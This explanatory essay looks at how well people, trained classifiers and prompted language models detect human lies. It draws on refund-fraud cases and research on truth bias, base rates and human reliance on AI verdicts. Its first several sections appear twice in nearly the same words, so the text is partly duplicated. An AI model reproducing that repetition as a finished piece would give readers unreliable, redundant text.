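# Can AI tell truth from deliberate human deception, and does it need to in order to outperform people?

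## What counts as deception, and how well do people detect it?

Deception detection is the attempt to tell honest communication from communication meant to mislead. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1940s, usually by asking volunteers to judge short recordings of people who are either lying or telling the truth. Computer scientists have also trained programs to detect deception in text for about 25 years. The problem has become more practical lately because software now helps decide refund and insurance claims, some of which are dishonest. How well can a learning system (a program that learns from examples rather than hand-written rules) separate honest from deceptive input? And does it have to, in order to do better than a person in the same job? Answering either question requires a definition of deception and a measure of how well people detect it.

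Naetive Studio, a British firm that makes customised mugs, received a refund request with a photograph of a smashed mug. Its founder, Mollie Warrington, told the BBC that the fragments "didn't even add up to make a mug", according to Media Drum World's *Shops face AI-faked photos of ‘broken’ goods in refund claims* (2026). She suspected that the customer had made the picture with AI. Her team asked for more photographs but got no reply, and the firm now has a second person and an AI tool check every refund photo. Warrington explained in Infobae's *Pequeños comercios de Reino Unido denuncian reembolsos fraudulentos* (2026) that the mugs can take up to eight weeks to make, so her staff know exactly what one looks like, even in pieces. The AI tool works without that experience, from an image and perhaps a line of complaint, and somebody will act on its answer.

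Nobody has shown that this customer did anything wrong. An honest buyer might also lose patience and stop replying. China Daily (2025) reported a case in which deception was confirmed. A Chinese crab seller named Gao paid a buyer 195 yuan for crabs that had supposedly arrived dead, then noticed that the numbers of males and females differed between the buyer's photos and videos. Police found that the buyer had faked the video with AI, and the buyer spent eight days in detention. Their investigation provided *ground truth*, meaning independent knowledge of whether the claim was honest. The customer with the mug is only under suspicion, and most claims that a refund desk sees also lack ground truth.

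### Falsehoods, mistakes, lies and gamed rules

Suppose a customer writes that a mug arrived broken when it actually arrived intact. The statement is false, but it isn't necessarily a lie. The customer is lying if they know the mug arrived intact, but has made an honest mistake if a flatmate dropped it while unpacking and didn't tell them.

Deception is an attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false, and a lie is deception through a statement. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2014) defines both terms in nearly the same way. He adds that communication can be honest without being accurate or complete, as long as the speaker does not intend to deceive.

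On this definition a true statement can deceive. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, give the example of someone who writes that the Earth revolves around the Sun, does not believe it, and writes it anyway to seem well informed. Belief and fact vary separately, which leaves four combinations:

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
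|---|---|---|
| **The speaker believes it** | Honest and correct | Honest mistake |
| **The speaker disbelieves it** | Deceptive, though accurate by accident | Ordinary lie |

Gaming a rule means meeting its letter while defeating its purpose. It does not fit anywhere in the table because it does not require a statement. A customer who wears a dress to a party and sends it back within the returns window may have said nothing false. If the returns form asks whether the dress is unworn and the customer ticks "yes", the customer has also lied.

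All of this applies equally when the listener is a machine. Media Drum World notes that the offence of fraud by false representation in English law, under the Fraud Act 2006, likewise covers statements made to a system or device as well as to a person.

### Why checking facts is a different job from catching liars

An automatic fact-checker searches for evidence about a claim and then assesses whether the evidence supports it. It does not consider what the author believes. A lie detector has to compare the claim with the author's beliefs, which are not recorded in any archive it could search.

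Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, built a collection of texts around this difference. They asked 164 people to write short German arguments for statements such as "eating watermelon seeds can cause indigestion", whether or not the writers believed them. The writers then reported what they believed. Of the 1,031 texts, 643 argued for a statement the writer did not believe, and the researchers labelled these deceptive. Two people could therefore argue for the same false claim about seeds, one sincerely and one not. A fact-checker should give both texts the same verdict, but a lie detector should flag only the insincere one. The same researchers complain in *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (2024) that work on both tasks often conflates factuality and deception.

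One objection is that a person who argues a position on request, as in a school debate, is hardly lying. The labels also rest on what writers say they believe, and writing an argument may change a writer's mind. Velutharambath and colleagues dealt with that possibility in their later study by asking writers what they believed both before and after writing. I think the first objection still applies to any laboratory lie told on instruction, and most research on human lie detection uses roughly that sort of lie.

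## What counts as deception, and how well do people detect it?

Deception detection is the attempt to tell honest communication from communication meant to mislead. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1940s, usually by asking volunteers to judge short recordings of people who are either lying or telling the truth. For about 25 years, computer scientists have also trained programs to detect deception in text. The problem has recently become more practical because software now helps decide refund requests and insurance claims, some of which are dishonest. How well can a learning system (a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules) separate honest from deceptive input? And does it need to do so to outperform a person in the same job? Answering either question requires a definition of deception and a measure of how well people detect it.

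Naetive Studio, a British firm that makes customised mugs, received a refund request with a photograph of a smashed mug. Its founder, Mollie Warrington, suspected that the customer had made the picture with AI. She told the BBC that the fragments "didn't even add up to make a mug", according to Media Drum World's *Shops face AI-faked photos of ‘broken’ goods in refund claims* (2026). Her team asked for more photographs and got no reply. The firm now has a second person and an AI tool check every refund photo. Warrington explained in Infobae's *Pequeños comercios de Reino Unido denuncian reembolsos fraudulentos* (2026) that the mugs can take up to eight weeks to make, so her staff know exactly what one looks like, even in pieces. The AI tool lacks this familiarity. It has only the image and perhaps a line of complaint to work from, and somebody will act on its answer.

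Nobody has shown that this customer did anything wrong. An honest buyer might also lose patience and stop replying. China Daily (2025) reported a clearer case, in which a Chinese crab seller named Gao paid a buyer 195 yuan for crabs that had supposedly arrived dead. Gao then noticed that the numbers of male and female crabs differed between the buyer's photos and videos. Police found that the buyer had faked the video with AI, and the buyer received eight days' detention. There is only a suspicion in the mug case, but the police investigation provided *ground truth* in the crab case, meaning independent knowledge of whether the claim was honest.

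### Falsehoods, mistakes, lies and gamed rules

Suppose a customer writes that a mug arrived broken when it in fact arrived whole. The false statement is a lie if the customer knows that the mug arrived whole, but an honest mistake if a flatmate unpacked it, dropped it and didn't tell the customer.

Deception is an attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false, and a lie is deception through a statement. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2014) uses nearly the same definitions and adds that honest communication need not be accurate or complete, so long as the speaker has no deceptive purpose.

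On this definition a true statement can deceive. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, give the example of someone who writes that the Earth revolves around the Sun, does not believe it, and writes it anyway to seem well informed. Belief and fact vary separately, which leaves four combinations:

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
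|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes it | Honest and correct | Honest mistake |
| The speaker disbelieves it | Deceptive, though accurate by accident | Ordinary lie |

Gaming is not in the table because it doesn't require a statement. Gaming a rule means following its wording while defeating its purpose. A customer who wears a dress to a party and then sends it back within the returns window may have said nothing false to anyone. But if the customer also ticks a box on the returns form to say the dress is unworn, the gaming includes a lie.

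All of this applies equally when the listener is a machine. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, fraud by false representation likewise covers statements to a system or device as well as to a person, as Media Drum World notes.

### Why checking facts is a different job from catching liars

An automatic fact-checker searches for evidence about a claim and then decides whether that evidence supports it, without considering the author's state of mind. A lie detector has to compare the claim with what the author believes, which it cannot look up in an archive.

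Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, built a collection of texts around this difference. They asked 164 people to write short German arguments for statements such as "eating watermelon seeds can cause indigestion", whether or not the writers believed them. Each writer then reported what they believed. The researchers labelled 643 of the 1,031 texts deceptive because the writer did not believe what they had argued for. Two people could therefore argue for the same false claim about seeds, one sincerely and one not. A fact-checker should reach the same verdict on both texts, while a lie detector should flag only the insincere one. In *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (2024), the same three researchers complain that work on fact-checking and deception detection often fails to separate whether a text is factual from whether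 it is deceptive.

The labels rest on what writers say they believe, and writing an argument may change a writer's mind. The later study by Velutharambath and colleagues addressed this by asking for beliefs both before and after the writing. A harder objection to answer is that someone who argues an assigned position, as in a school debate, is hardly lying. That objection also applies to many laboratory studies in which people lie because an experimenter told them to.

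A refund desk often needs to know only whether the claim is true. If the customer returns the mug and it is whole, the refund doesn't depend on what the customer believed. Those beliefs matter if the shop wants to ban the customer, call the police, or predict whether their next claim will also be false. Whether a photograph is genuine is a separate question. Financial Express' *When customers are deceivers* describes food-delivery customers who put a hair in their own food and photograph it. The photograph is authentic and shows a real hair, but the complaint it supports is a lie.

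### Three routes into a learning system

People can deceive a learning system through what they tell it, what they put in its data, and how they act under its rules.

Faked refund photos and forged receipts deceive by telling someone something false. The deceiver submits them with a request to get one decision. According to *Zomato CEO Deepinder Goyal exposes rising refund fraud*, the usual targets are automated refund systems that rely heavily on customers' own images, because a customer may get the money without returning anything.

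Deception can happen earlier, through the data a system learns from. A seller who posts fake reviews is lying to shoppers and to any program that later learns from those reviews which products are good. Placing false or harmful material in a system's training data is called *data poisoning*. By the time the program makes a bad recommendation, there may be no suspicious message left to examine.

Conduct may also count as deception. A customer might add a lamp to an order to reach the free-delivery threshold, then return it. The customer has broken no rule and told no lie, so a program that looks for false sentences would find none.

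Psychologists have studied almost no form of deception except telling, so the human baseline that follows doesn't measure how well people spot planted data or gamed rules.

### Fifty-four per cent

The standard figure for how well people detect deception comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 messages from 16 strangers. Each message lasted about 52 seconds, and usually half were lies. The judges had no training or equipment and had to answer immediately.

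People correctly judged whether someone was lying or telling the truth 53.98% of the time on average, or 53.46% when the more precise studies are weighted more heavily. Guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61.34% of the truths and 47.55% of the lies.

Judges detected lies slightly better than chance, even though they caught fewer than half of them. They called about 57% of all statements true. Someone who answered at random with that same leaning would label 43% of the lies as lies, and the judges did four or five points better. Their leaning is called *truth bias*, the tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. The tendency to judge statements to be lies whether or not they are is called *lie bias*.

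Very little changes average accuracy. In 19 studies, experts such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors did no better than laypeople who judged the same messages. People who only saw the speaker scored 50.5%, and those who also heard the speaker scored 54%. Prior exposure to the speaker raised accuracy from about 52% to about 56%. Scores for the 292 groups with an available percentage ranged from 31% to 73%, but the extreme scores come from small studies, and Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional 70% to luck.

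They did not conclude, however, that people have no ability at all. Relative to the differences between judges, the gap between how honest truths and lies appear is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This is consistent with the percentage of correct judgments, because judges differ so little from each other that even a small average edge looks respectable on that scale. For someone who has to approve refunds, the percentage of correct judgments is the more useful figure.

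### Weak cues

A *cue* is a feature of speech, writing or behaviour that differs on average between honest and deceptive people. Lie detection could fail because people watch for the wrong cues, or because even the right ones carry little information. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested these two explanations against each other. In one of their four analyses, they measured how strongly each of 66 behaviours correlated with judgments that a speaker was lying, using 153 samples. The impression that a speaker was incompetent correlated strongly with these judgments, at 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match.

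In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier research as concluding that judges rely largely on valid cues, but that these cues are weak. Yet in surveys cited by Levine (2018), people everywhere say that liars avoid eye contact, and nonverbal signs of that kind are among the least informative. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that people may use better cues than they can name. If so, correcting the belief about eye contact will not help much, because that belief was not driving people's judgments.

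Levine argues in *Deception and Deception Detection* that average accuracy is so consistently 54% because most people lie well and a few lie so badly that anyone can tell. If 16% of liars were obvious to every judge and judges guessed at random about everyone else, accuracy on an even mix of truths and lies would be 54%. Levine also finds that some people come across as honest and others do not, and that for most of them this has little to do with whether they are honest.

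### Why believing people is usually sensible

Levine's *truth-default theory* addresses the other half of the problem, the truth bias. It holds that people usually believe a statement without considering whether it is true, unless something makes them suspicious. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties as typical triggers. In Gao's case, the trigger was a miscount of crabs, which came after the refund had been sent.

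The default makes sense because most communication is honest, and because a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. Take a setting in which one statement in twenty is a lie. Someone who believes everything is right 95% of the time, with no effort. Someone who stops to judge each statement with the skill of an average laboratory participant does much worse, and a formula that Levine developed with Hee Sun Park gives the amount:

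overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

If 5% of statements are false, the Bond and DePaulo figures give an accuracy of 0.6134 × 0.95 + 0.4755 × 0.05, or about 61%. If half are false, they give 54%. The usual 54% figure is therefore partly a product of the experiments, nearly all of which used an even split that few real settings have. This even split is also a main concern of a reanalysis, *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025). Even the 61% is a little unfair to people, since an experiment forces them to judge statements they would otherwise have accepted without thought.

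According to a rival account, the adaptive lie detector, people have no fixed default and make an informed guess from what they know about the situation when the speaker's behaviour offers no useful clues. Levine and Street compare the two accounts in *Lie–truth judgments* and find that they agree on many predictions despite proposing very different mental processes. On either account, trust is a reasonable policy for people who have only weak cues to deception and deal mostly with honest speakers.

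Others can also exploit this policy. Bond and DePaulo observe that liars who can choose where to lie should go where people are most trusting. The fraud chief of Starling Bank similarly said that the shops most at risk of refund fraud are those that pay without asking for the goods back, and that a fraudster needs to succeed only occasionally. The share of lies in a setting can therefore rise because the people in it are trusting, which would lower the 95% in the example above.

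### What good interviewers do

People can do better than 54% at detecting lies when they question the speaker in ways that make lying harder, instead of only watching. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), a review of automated lie detection, cites a pooled figure of 71% for interviews designed to make lying mentally harder, against 56% for standard interviews. The idea is that liars already have to invent a story and keep it consistent, so extra demands hurt them more than honest people, who only have to remember. An interviewer might ask for the events in reverse order or a sketch of the room, or ask a question that nobody would have rehearsed.

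Scoring transcripts against a fixed checklist of details, such as sensory descriptions, times and places, is about 70% accurate at detecting lies. Holding back evidence until the suspect has committed to an account is also about 70% accurate.

Bond and DePaulo's warning about lucky 70% results applies less here, because these results are averages over many studies and concern the aided judgments that Bond and DePaulo deliberately left out. However, the methods need a conversation with each suspect or a trained person to score each transcript, which costs too much for thousands of refund claims. Unexpected questions and sketches have also given inconsistent results outside Western populations, according to research reviewed by Velutharambath and colleagues. Levine reports that people who merely watch someone answer questions believe that person more and detect lies no better. To improve accuracy,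 a question has to draw out something that a liar would struggle to supply.

Shops use a similar check. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* describes a customer who sent the bedding company Boll & Branch photos of torn sheets that looked AI-made. Staff asked to see the tear on a video call, which would take an honest customer a minute, and the customer never replied.

Outside the laboratory, most lies that people discover come to light days, weeks or months later, through physical evidence, a third party or a confession. The 54% figure measures snap judgments of strangers, made with no evidence to check. Anyone comparing it with a machine's performance should state whether the machine also had no evidence to check.

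### What a 74% detector does to honest people

Accuracy is a poor guide for anyone who has to act on an accusation. Two other measures help: *recall*, the share of lies that a detector flags, and *precision*, the share of flagged statements that are lies. Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of statements in a setting that are deceptive.

A detector that is right 74% of the time on both lies and truths would be close to the average that Loconte and colleagues found for trained text classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases). If it checks 1,000 messages, of which 50 are lies, it catches 37 of the lies, so its recall is 74%. It also flags 26% of the 950 honest messages, which is 247. Of the 284 messages it flags, 37 are lies, so its precision is 13%. The table compares this with people who judge at the Bond and DePaulo rates, and with someone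 who believes everything.

| | Lies caught, of 50 | Honest messages flagged, of 950 | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 37 | 247 | 13% | 74% |
| People | 24 | 367 | 6% | 61% |
| Believing everything | 0 | 0 | – | 95% |

The detector is clearly better than the people, whose accusations are barely more reliable than choosing messages at random, which would be right 5% of the time. But seven of every eight messages it flags are honest, and its overall accuracy is lower than if it believed every message and caught no liars. Real detectors show the same weakness. When nine in ten statements belong to one class, Loconte and colleagues estimate an average accuracy of 83.6%, less than the 90% achieved by always giving the more common answer.

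These numbers depend mostly on the base rate. With an even split of lies and truths, the same detector has a precision of 74%. American retailers consider about 14% of returns fraudulent, according to an industry estimate quoted by Modern Retail, and at that rate precision would be 32%. The human row may not hold when lies are rarer, because its rates come from experiments in which half the messages were lies. People who expected few lies would probably flag fewer messages.

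Whether it is useful that 13% of flagged messages are lies depends on what the shop does with them. The flagged messages make up 28% of all messages and contain 74% of the lies, so the shop can save a lot of checking by politely asking only those customers to send the mug back. Accusing them all of lying, however, would insult 247 honest customers to catch 37 liars.

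## Can a machine tell from words, voice or face that someone is lying?

Most of the programs behind the 74% average were trained on fake reviews, accounts of past events and similar collections, and few have been used on refund claims. A program's score depends heavily on where its texts came from and how the lies among them were identified.

### How to train a lie detector

A typical detector is the one von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. To collect true and false statements, the researchers asked 986 people to write about something they planned to do the next weekend, and then about another participant's plan as if it were their own. Writers earned £2 if a later reader believed the false statement. After removing careless answers, the researchers had 1,536 statements, half of them true.

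The second step turns each statement into a list of numbers so that a program can do arithmetic on it. An old method counts words from particular categories, such as pronouns or words about time. A newer one uses *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The detector in this example used BERT, an open-source language model from Google that represents text this way.

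Then comes training. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the program gives each number x a weight w and combines them:

probability that the statement is a lie = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Training adjusts the weights, and the constant b, until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. BERT is trained on the same principle, with millions of weights and a more complicated formula. Training finds whatever separates the statements labelled true from those labelled false, whether or not it has anything to do with lying. If all the liars had typed on phones, for example, the model could separate the two groups by phone typos.

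Finally, the researchers have to test the program on statements it did not train on. Von Schenk and colleagues used *cross-validation*. They divided their statements into five groups, trained the program on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. The program was right 66.9% of the time. It identified 80.8% of the lies but only 52.9% of the true statements, and wrongly labelled the rest as lies.

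People who read a sample of the same statements were right 46.5% of the time, no better than guessing. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* cites a study of interview transcripts in which laypeople scored 54.7%, experts 59.4% and the best program 77.3%.

So a trained program can beat unaided readers on the same text, but it has an advantage. The weekend-plan detector had trained on more than 1,200 plans labelled true or false, while each human judge read a single statement. Cross-validation also doesn't show how well the detector would work on an insurance claim, because every test statement came from the same exercise as the training statements.

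### Twenty-five years of results

Loconte and colleagues' October 2026 review collected 289 reports on such detectors, covering 6,136 trained models. They could pool 3,653 of these models, from 161 reports and 97 datasets. The others lacked an accuracy figure or another necessary detail, or compared something other than lies with truths. The average accuracy, adjusted to an even mix of lies and truths, was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%).

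They then estimated how much each choice of method or data changed the result, holding the other choices constant:

| Choice | Compared with | Difference in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Word categories and other simple text statistics | +1.5 |
| Transformer models such as BERT | Older statistical methods | +3.5 |
| Large language models | Older statistical methods | −1.2 |
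| Testing on a different dataset | Cross-validation | −4.7 |
| Labels that nobody can verify | Labels that someone can verify | +5.7 |
| Data from online experiments | Data from offline experiments | +18.5 |

The first three rows are surprising, given how much language technology improved over the period. BERT-style models brought a modest gain, and the much larger models that followed brought none. The comparison isn't quite fair, because researchers usually trained the BERT-style models on labelled lies but mostly just prompted the large language models for a verdict. The large language model estimate also comes from only 12 reports.

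The average drop in performance on a different dataset looks mild, but individual drops can be large. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which a detector that worked on deceptive opinions did no better than chance on deceptive intentions. Researchers had tested only 24% of the models on an independent dataset, so nobody knows how large the drop would be for most published detectors.

The labels are a bigger worry. Only 36 of the 289 reports, or 12.46%, used data in which someone could verify every statement, for instance because participants described an object or a video that the researchers also had. In another 38%, researchers told some participants to lie and others to be honest, and trusted them to comply. In about a quarter, researchers inferred the labels, sometimes from court verdicts or the impressions of human raters. Since people can barely tell lies from truths, a program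 trained on raters' impressions mostly learns what people find suspicious.

### Is there a ceiling at 70–75%?

Loconte and colleagues think there is a limit to how accurately lies can be detected from words, at least under current research practices. Their main argument is that very different methods, including checklist scoring, mentally demanding interviews and trained programs, all reach 70% to 74% accuracy. Methods that rely on a single cue do worse, at 55% to 60%, and an earlier meta-analysis put the theoretical limit for combining several cues at about 68%. If unrelated methods all level off at about the same accuracy, perhaps a liar's words don't contain enough information to do better.

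But the 74.4% average includes every model in each report, even the weaker ones that researchers had built for comparison, so it is not an upper limit. About 99.6% of the variation in the pooled scores reflects differences between studies rather than chance. Predicted accuracy is 62% for offline experiments and 85% for online studies without full random assignment, so the 70–75% band is the middle of a wide range.

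Some of the high scores are probably inflated. The most popular data, used in 74 of the 289 reports, are hotel reviews, with genuine ones from TripAdvisor and fake ones by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A program can do well on them by telling travellers from paid workers, even if it has learned nothing about deception. The review also has no statistical test for publication bias, so its average could be missing failed detectors that nobody wrote up.

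Bad labels can also push scores down. Suppose a detector has a true accuracy of *a*, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy is then

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

A detector that is actually right 80% of the time would score 74% if one label in ten were wrong. On this account, labeling errors in the datasets would limit scores, and better programs could not exceed that limit.

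Either weak cues or bad labels would therefore explain the lack of progress from newer methods. Accuracy was 5.7 points lower where researchers could verify the labels than where they had to trust participants to follow instructions. If bad labels were making excellent detectors look worse than they are, accuracy should have been higher with verifiable labels. The result counts against that explanation, although the analysis included only 21 reports with verifiable labels.

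The same statistical model predicts an accuracy of 12.8% for the least reliable labels. Reversing the answers of such a detector would make it 87.2% accurate. Loconte and colleagues warn that the 12.8% estimate mixes the effect of the labels with that of the datasets, which is a reason to be cautious about the neighbouring estimates too.

It seems safest to treat 74% as detectors' typical score on the data available to researchers. It is still unclear whether detectors could do much better from words alone. Finding out would require testing the same detectors on verified lies from new people in several settings. Loconte and colleagues propose building a large shared dataset in many languages and eventually training a general model of deception on it.

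### Asking a language model for a verdict

Someone can paste a statement into a general language model and ask whether the writer was lying, without first training the model on labelled lies. This is much easier than building a detector, so it is probably what a small business would try.

In early tests, language models judged statements to be true more often than people did. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) compared people with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on nearly 1,000 judgments. People called 59% to 64% of the statements true, depending on the prompt, while the models called 67% to 99% true. When asked a neutral question, GPT-3.5 identified about one lie in a hundred.

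In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) repeated the exercise with eight newer models, including some *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Each model judged 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under three prompts. In one prompt the researchers asked neutrally whether the writer was lying, in another they mentioned that the text might be deceptive, and in the third they stated that half of the texts were deceptive. In each cell of the table, the first number is accuracy and the second is the share of texts judged true. The GPT-3.5 row comes from the earlier study, which also used other texts.

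| Model | Neutral question | Deception mentioned | Told that half are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.4% / 99.4% | 53.2% / 97.2% | 61.3% / 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.5% / 79.5% | 58.5% / 65.5% | 55.5% / 55.5% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 67.0% / 57.5% | 74.5% / 49.5% | 67.0% / 56.5% |

For the first two models, the prompt changed the share judged true much more than it changed the accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, caught 33% of the lies with the first prompt and 50% with the last, but its accuracy on genuine reviews fell from 92% to 61%. The last prompt made the model more likely to call any text deceptive, not better at picking the right ones, so the results on lies alone would wrongly suggest that the prompt had helped.

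OpenAI's o3 did better than the others in the table, with an accuracy of 74.5%, which matches the average for trained detectors. But with only 200 reviews, each accuracy figure could be off by six or seven points either way, so the apparent benefit of mentioning deception could be luck. These are also the hotel reviews in which genuine and fake texts came from different places. They have been in circulation since 2011, so the models may have seen them in training.

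Reasoning did not reliably help. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 called 92.5% of the reviews true under the neutral prompt and was right 52.5% of the time. Its non-reasoning counterpart, V3, called 60% true and was right 54% of the time.

#### When the model suspects everyone

A model can also err in the other direction. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's gemini-1.5-flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people described their feelings about friends, and it called 71.7% of those statements true. When people were questioned about whether they had cheated, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. Assigning the model a persona, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, made no meaningful difference.

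The model's worst result was 15.9% accuracy, on interviews that human judges get right more than 70% of the time. The recordings in that test had an *ecological base rate*, meaning the proportion of liars that occurred naturally rather than one the experimenters chose.

A model that judges most people to be lying can score far below 50% when most of them are honest, even if it hasn't learned to read the cues backwards. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a university news release, reports that in one of the 12 studies the model correctly judged 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. Those rates would give 53% accuracy if half the people were lying, but only 23% if one in twenty were.

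#### Giving the model a theory

The models may lack expertise. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested this by giving four models seven theories of deception. Where possible, they asked the researchers behind each theory to choose its most important publications. For each statement, a program searched the literature on one theory for relevant passages and added six of them to the model's prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. In a comparison condition, the model received only a summary of the theory's main principles.

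The models made 39,200 judgments of 700 statements from five datasets. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, about the same as the average for people. Access to the literature made no difference. Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them.

The theory a model received affected its bias more than its accuracy. Across the seven theories, accuracy ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, while the share of statements judged true ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. Models judged the fewest statements true when given the *verifiability approach*, which treats missing details as suspicious because it holds that honest people offer details someone could check and liars avoid them. They judged the most statements true when given Levine's own truth-default theory, which treats honesty as normal.

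This is a problem for anyone who tunes a model by rewriting its instructions. A shop that tries a stricter prompt will see more flagged claims and may take this as progress. It can only tell whether the model has improved by checking the flagged claims, and some of the accepted ones, against independent evidence.

#### Newer models and easier cases

The four models in the theory study were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate and also the most inclined to believe. There appear to be no published tests of the strongest models of late 2026 on this task, so the 54.6% isn't necessarily a limit on what current models can do. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released in the same week as o3, scored 54.5% under the neutral prompt. The gap between the two suggests that the choice of model can matter a good deal on at least some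 material.

Markowitz and Levine report a much higher result from Miah and colleagues, in which models such as GPT-4o scored nearly 80% on transcripts from real trials, but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Courtroom lies may be easier to spot because more is at stake. However, the transcripts include famous cases such as the trial of Jodi Arias, and the testimony is labelled according to the verdicts. If a model's training data included the verdict, the model could give the right answer without detecting any sign of lying in the testimony.

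### Voice, face and video

Detectors that use video start by measuring the face and voice. Software estimates how strongly particular facial muscles are moving, how often the person blinks, where they are looking and which emotion the face seems to express. Other software turns the sound into a *spectrogram*, a picture of how much energy the voice has at each pitch over time. As with text, researchers then train a classifier on labelled examples.

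The datasets are small. One has 121 courtroom clips, another has 325 recordings of 35 people describing pictures, and a third has 320 recordings of 80 people talking about someone they like or dislike. A program trained on 35 people can easily learn their individual habits, so the important test is whether it works on people who weren't in its training data. Two recent competitions tested this directly.

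*SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. Competitors trained their detectors on those three datasets, and the organisers scored them on different data. The best of the 21 teams reached 62.4%, and the next two reached 60.4% and 58.9%.

The following year's competition added clips from an American talk-show game to the training data and used a British comedy panel show for the first stage of testing. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *SVC 2026* that the best of 18 teams reached 71.4% accuracy in the final results, while the second and third reached 57.6% and 57.2%. The second and third teams' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100, were about 8 and 11. On the organisers' definition, scores that low mean the detectors correctly identified almost no lies. They must have given nearly the same answer for every clip, so their accuracy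 probably reflects the mix of clips more than any skill.

The winning team took the unusual step of converting the facial measurements into written descriptions, such as a note that a certain muscle was clearly active. A large language model analysed these for signs of mental effort or conflicting emotions, and the detector combined that analysis with the other measurements. The 71.4% is encouraging, but it is a single result, the best in a competition where the runners-up had learned almost nothing that transferred. The rise from 62.4% doesn't measure a year's progress, because the training and test data changed.

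Both competitions changed the people and the setting together, so their results can't show how much each change contributed to the failures. A detector might work on new speakers in a familiar kind of interview and still fail on a comedian who lies for laughs. The scores suggest that a shop considering a detector for video calls with customers has little reason to trust one trained elsewhere.

### What people do with the verdict

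In most proposals, a person sees the machine's verdict and makes the final decision. Von Schenk and colleagues tested this arrangement with their weekend-plan detector. They recruited 2,040 people, who each judged one statement and earned 50p if they were right. An accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The judges knew that half of the statements were false.

Without the detector, judges accused 19% of writers of lying. Judges who automatically received its verdict accused 40% of writers when the verdict was "lie" and 13% when it was "truth". A third group could buy the verdict for 5p, and 31% of them did. Buyers accused 85% of writers when the verdict was "lie".

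The accusations came mainly from the verdict itself, rather than from buyers being more accusatory people, though people followed the verdict much more readily when they had chosen to see it. To check this, the researchers let a fourth group request the verdict, then told those who did that it was unavailable. Those who had asked for it accused 28% of writers, compared with 21% among those who had not asked, a difference that was not statistically significant.

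More accusations did not make the judges much more accurate. Judges who automatically received the detector's verdict were right 56.5% of the time, and the group that could buy it was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the detector alone. The error rates imply that a judge who always followed the detector would have caught 81% of the liars, compared with 16% for unaided judges, but would also have accused 47% of the honest writers, compared with 23%.

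*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* examined how people respond to AI verdicts presented with more or less confidence. The 373 participants read accounts of accidents, operations and missed deadlines, each with a verdict attributed to an AI. The researchers had invented the verdicts so that either 54% or 89% were right. Each verdict appeared on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants answered on the same scale.

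People moved further from an accurate AI's verdict as its confidence rose, especially when the verdict was "lie", though the researchers had expected them to stay closer when it was confident. On average, people shifted "lie" verdicts 19 points towards the truthful end, but "truth" verdicts only 5 points the other way.

The scale accounts for some of this shift, because anyone who prefers moderate answers will end up further from a verdict of −45 than from one of −5. But the shift grew with confidence only for accusations, not for verdicts of "truth", so the scale can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that people dislike the social cost of calling someone a liar. Participants who thought they were better than the AI also departed from its verdicts more.

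People's corrections lowered the accurate AI's score from 0.90 to 0.76 and made no significant difference to the inaccurate AI's. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement is rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing would score 0.5. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, human involvement reduced a detector's accuracy from 69% to chance.

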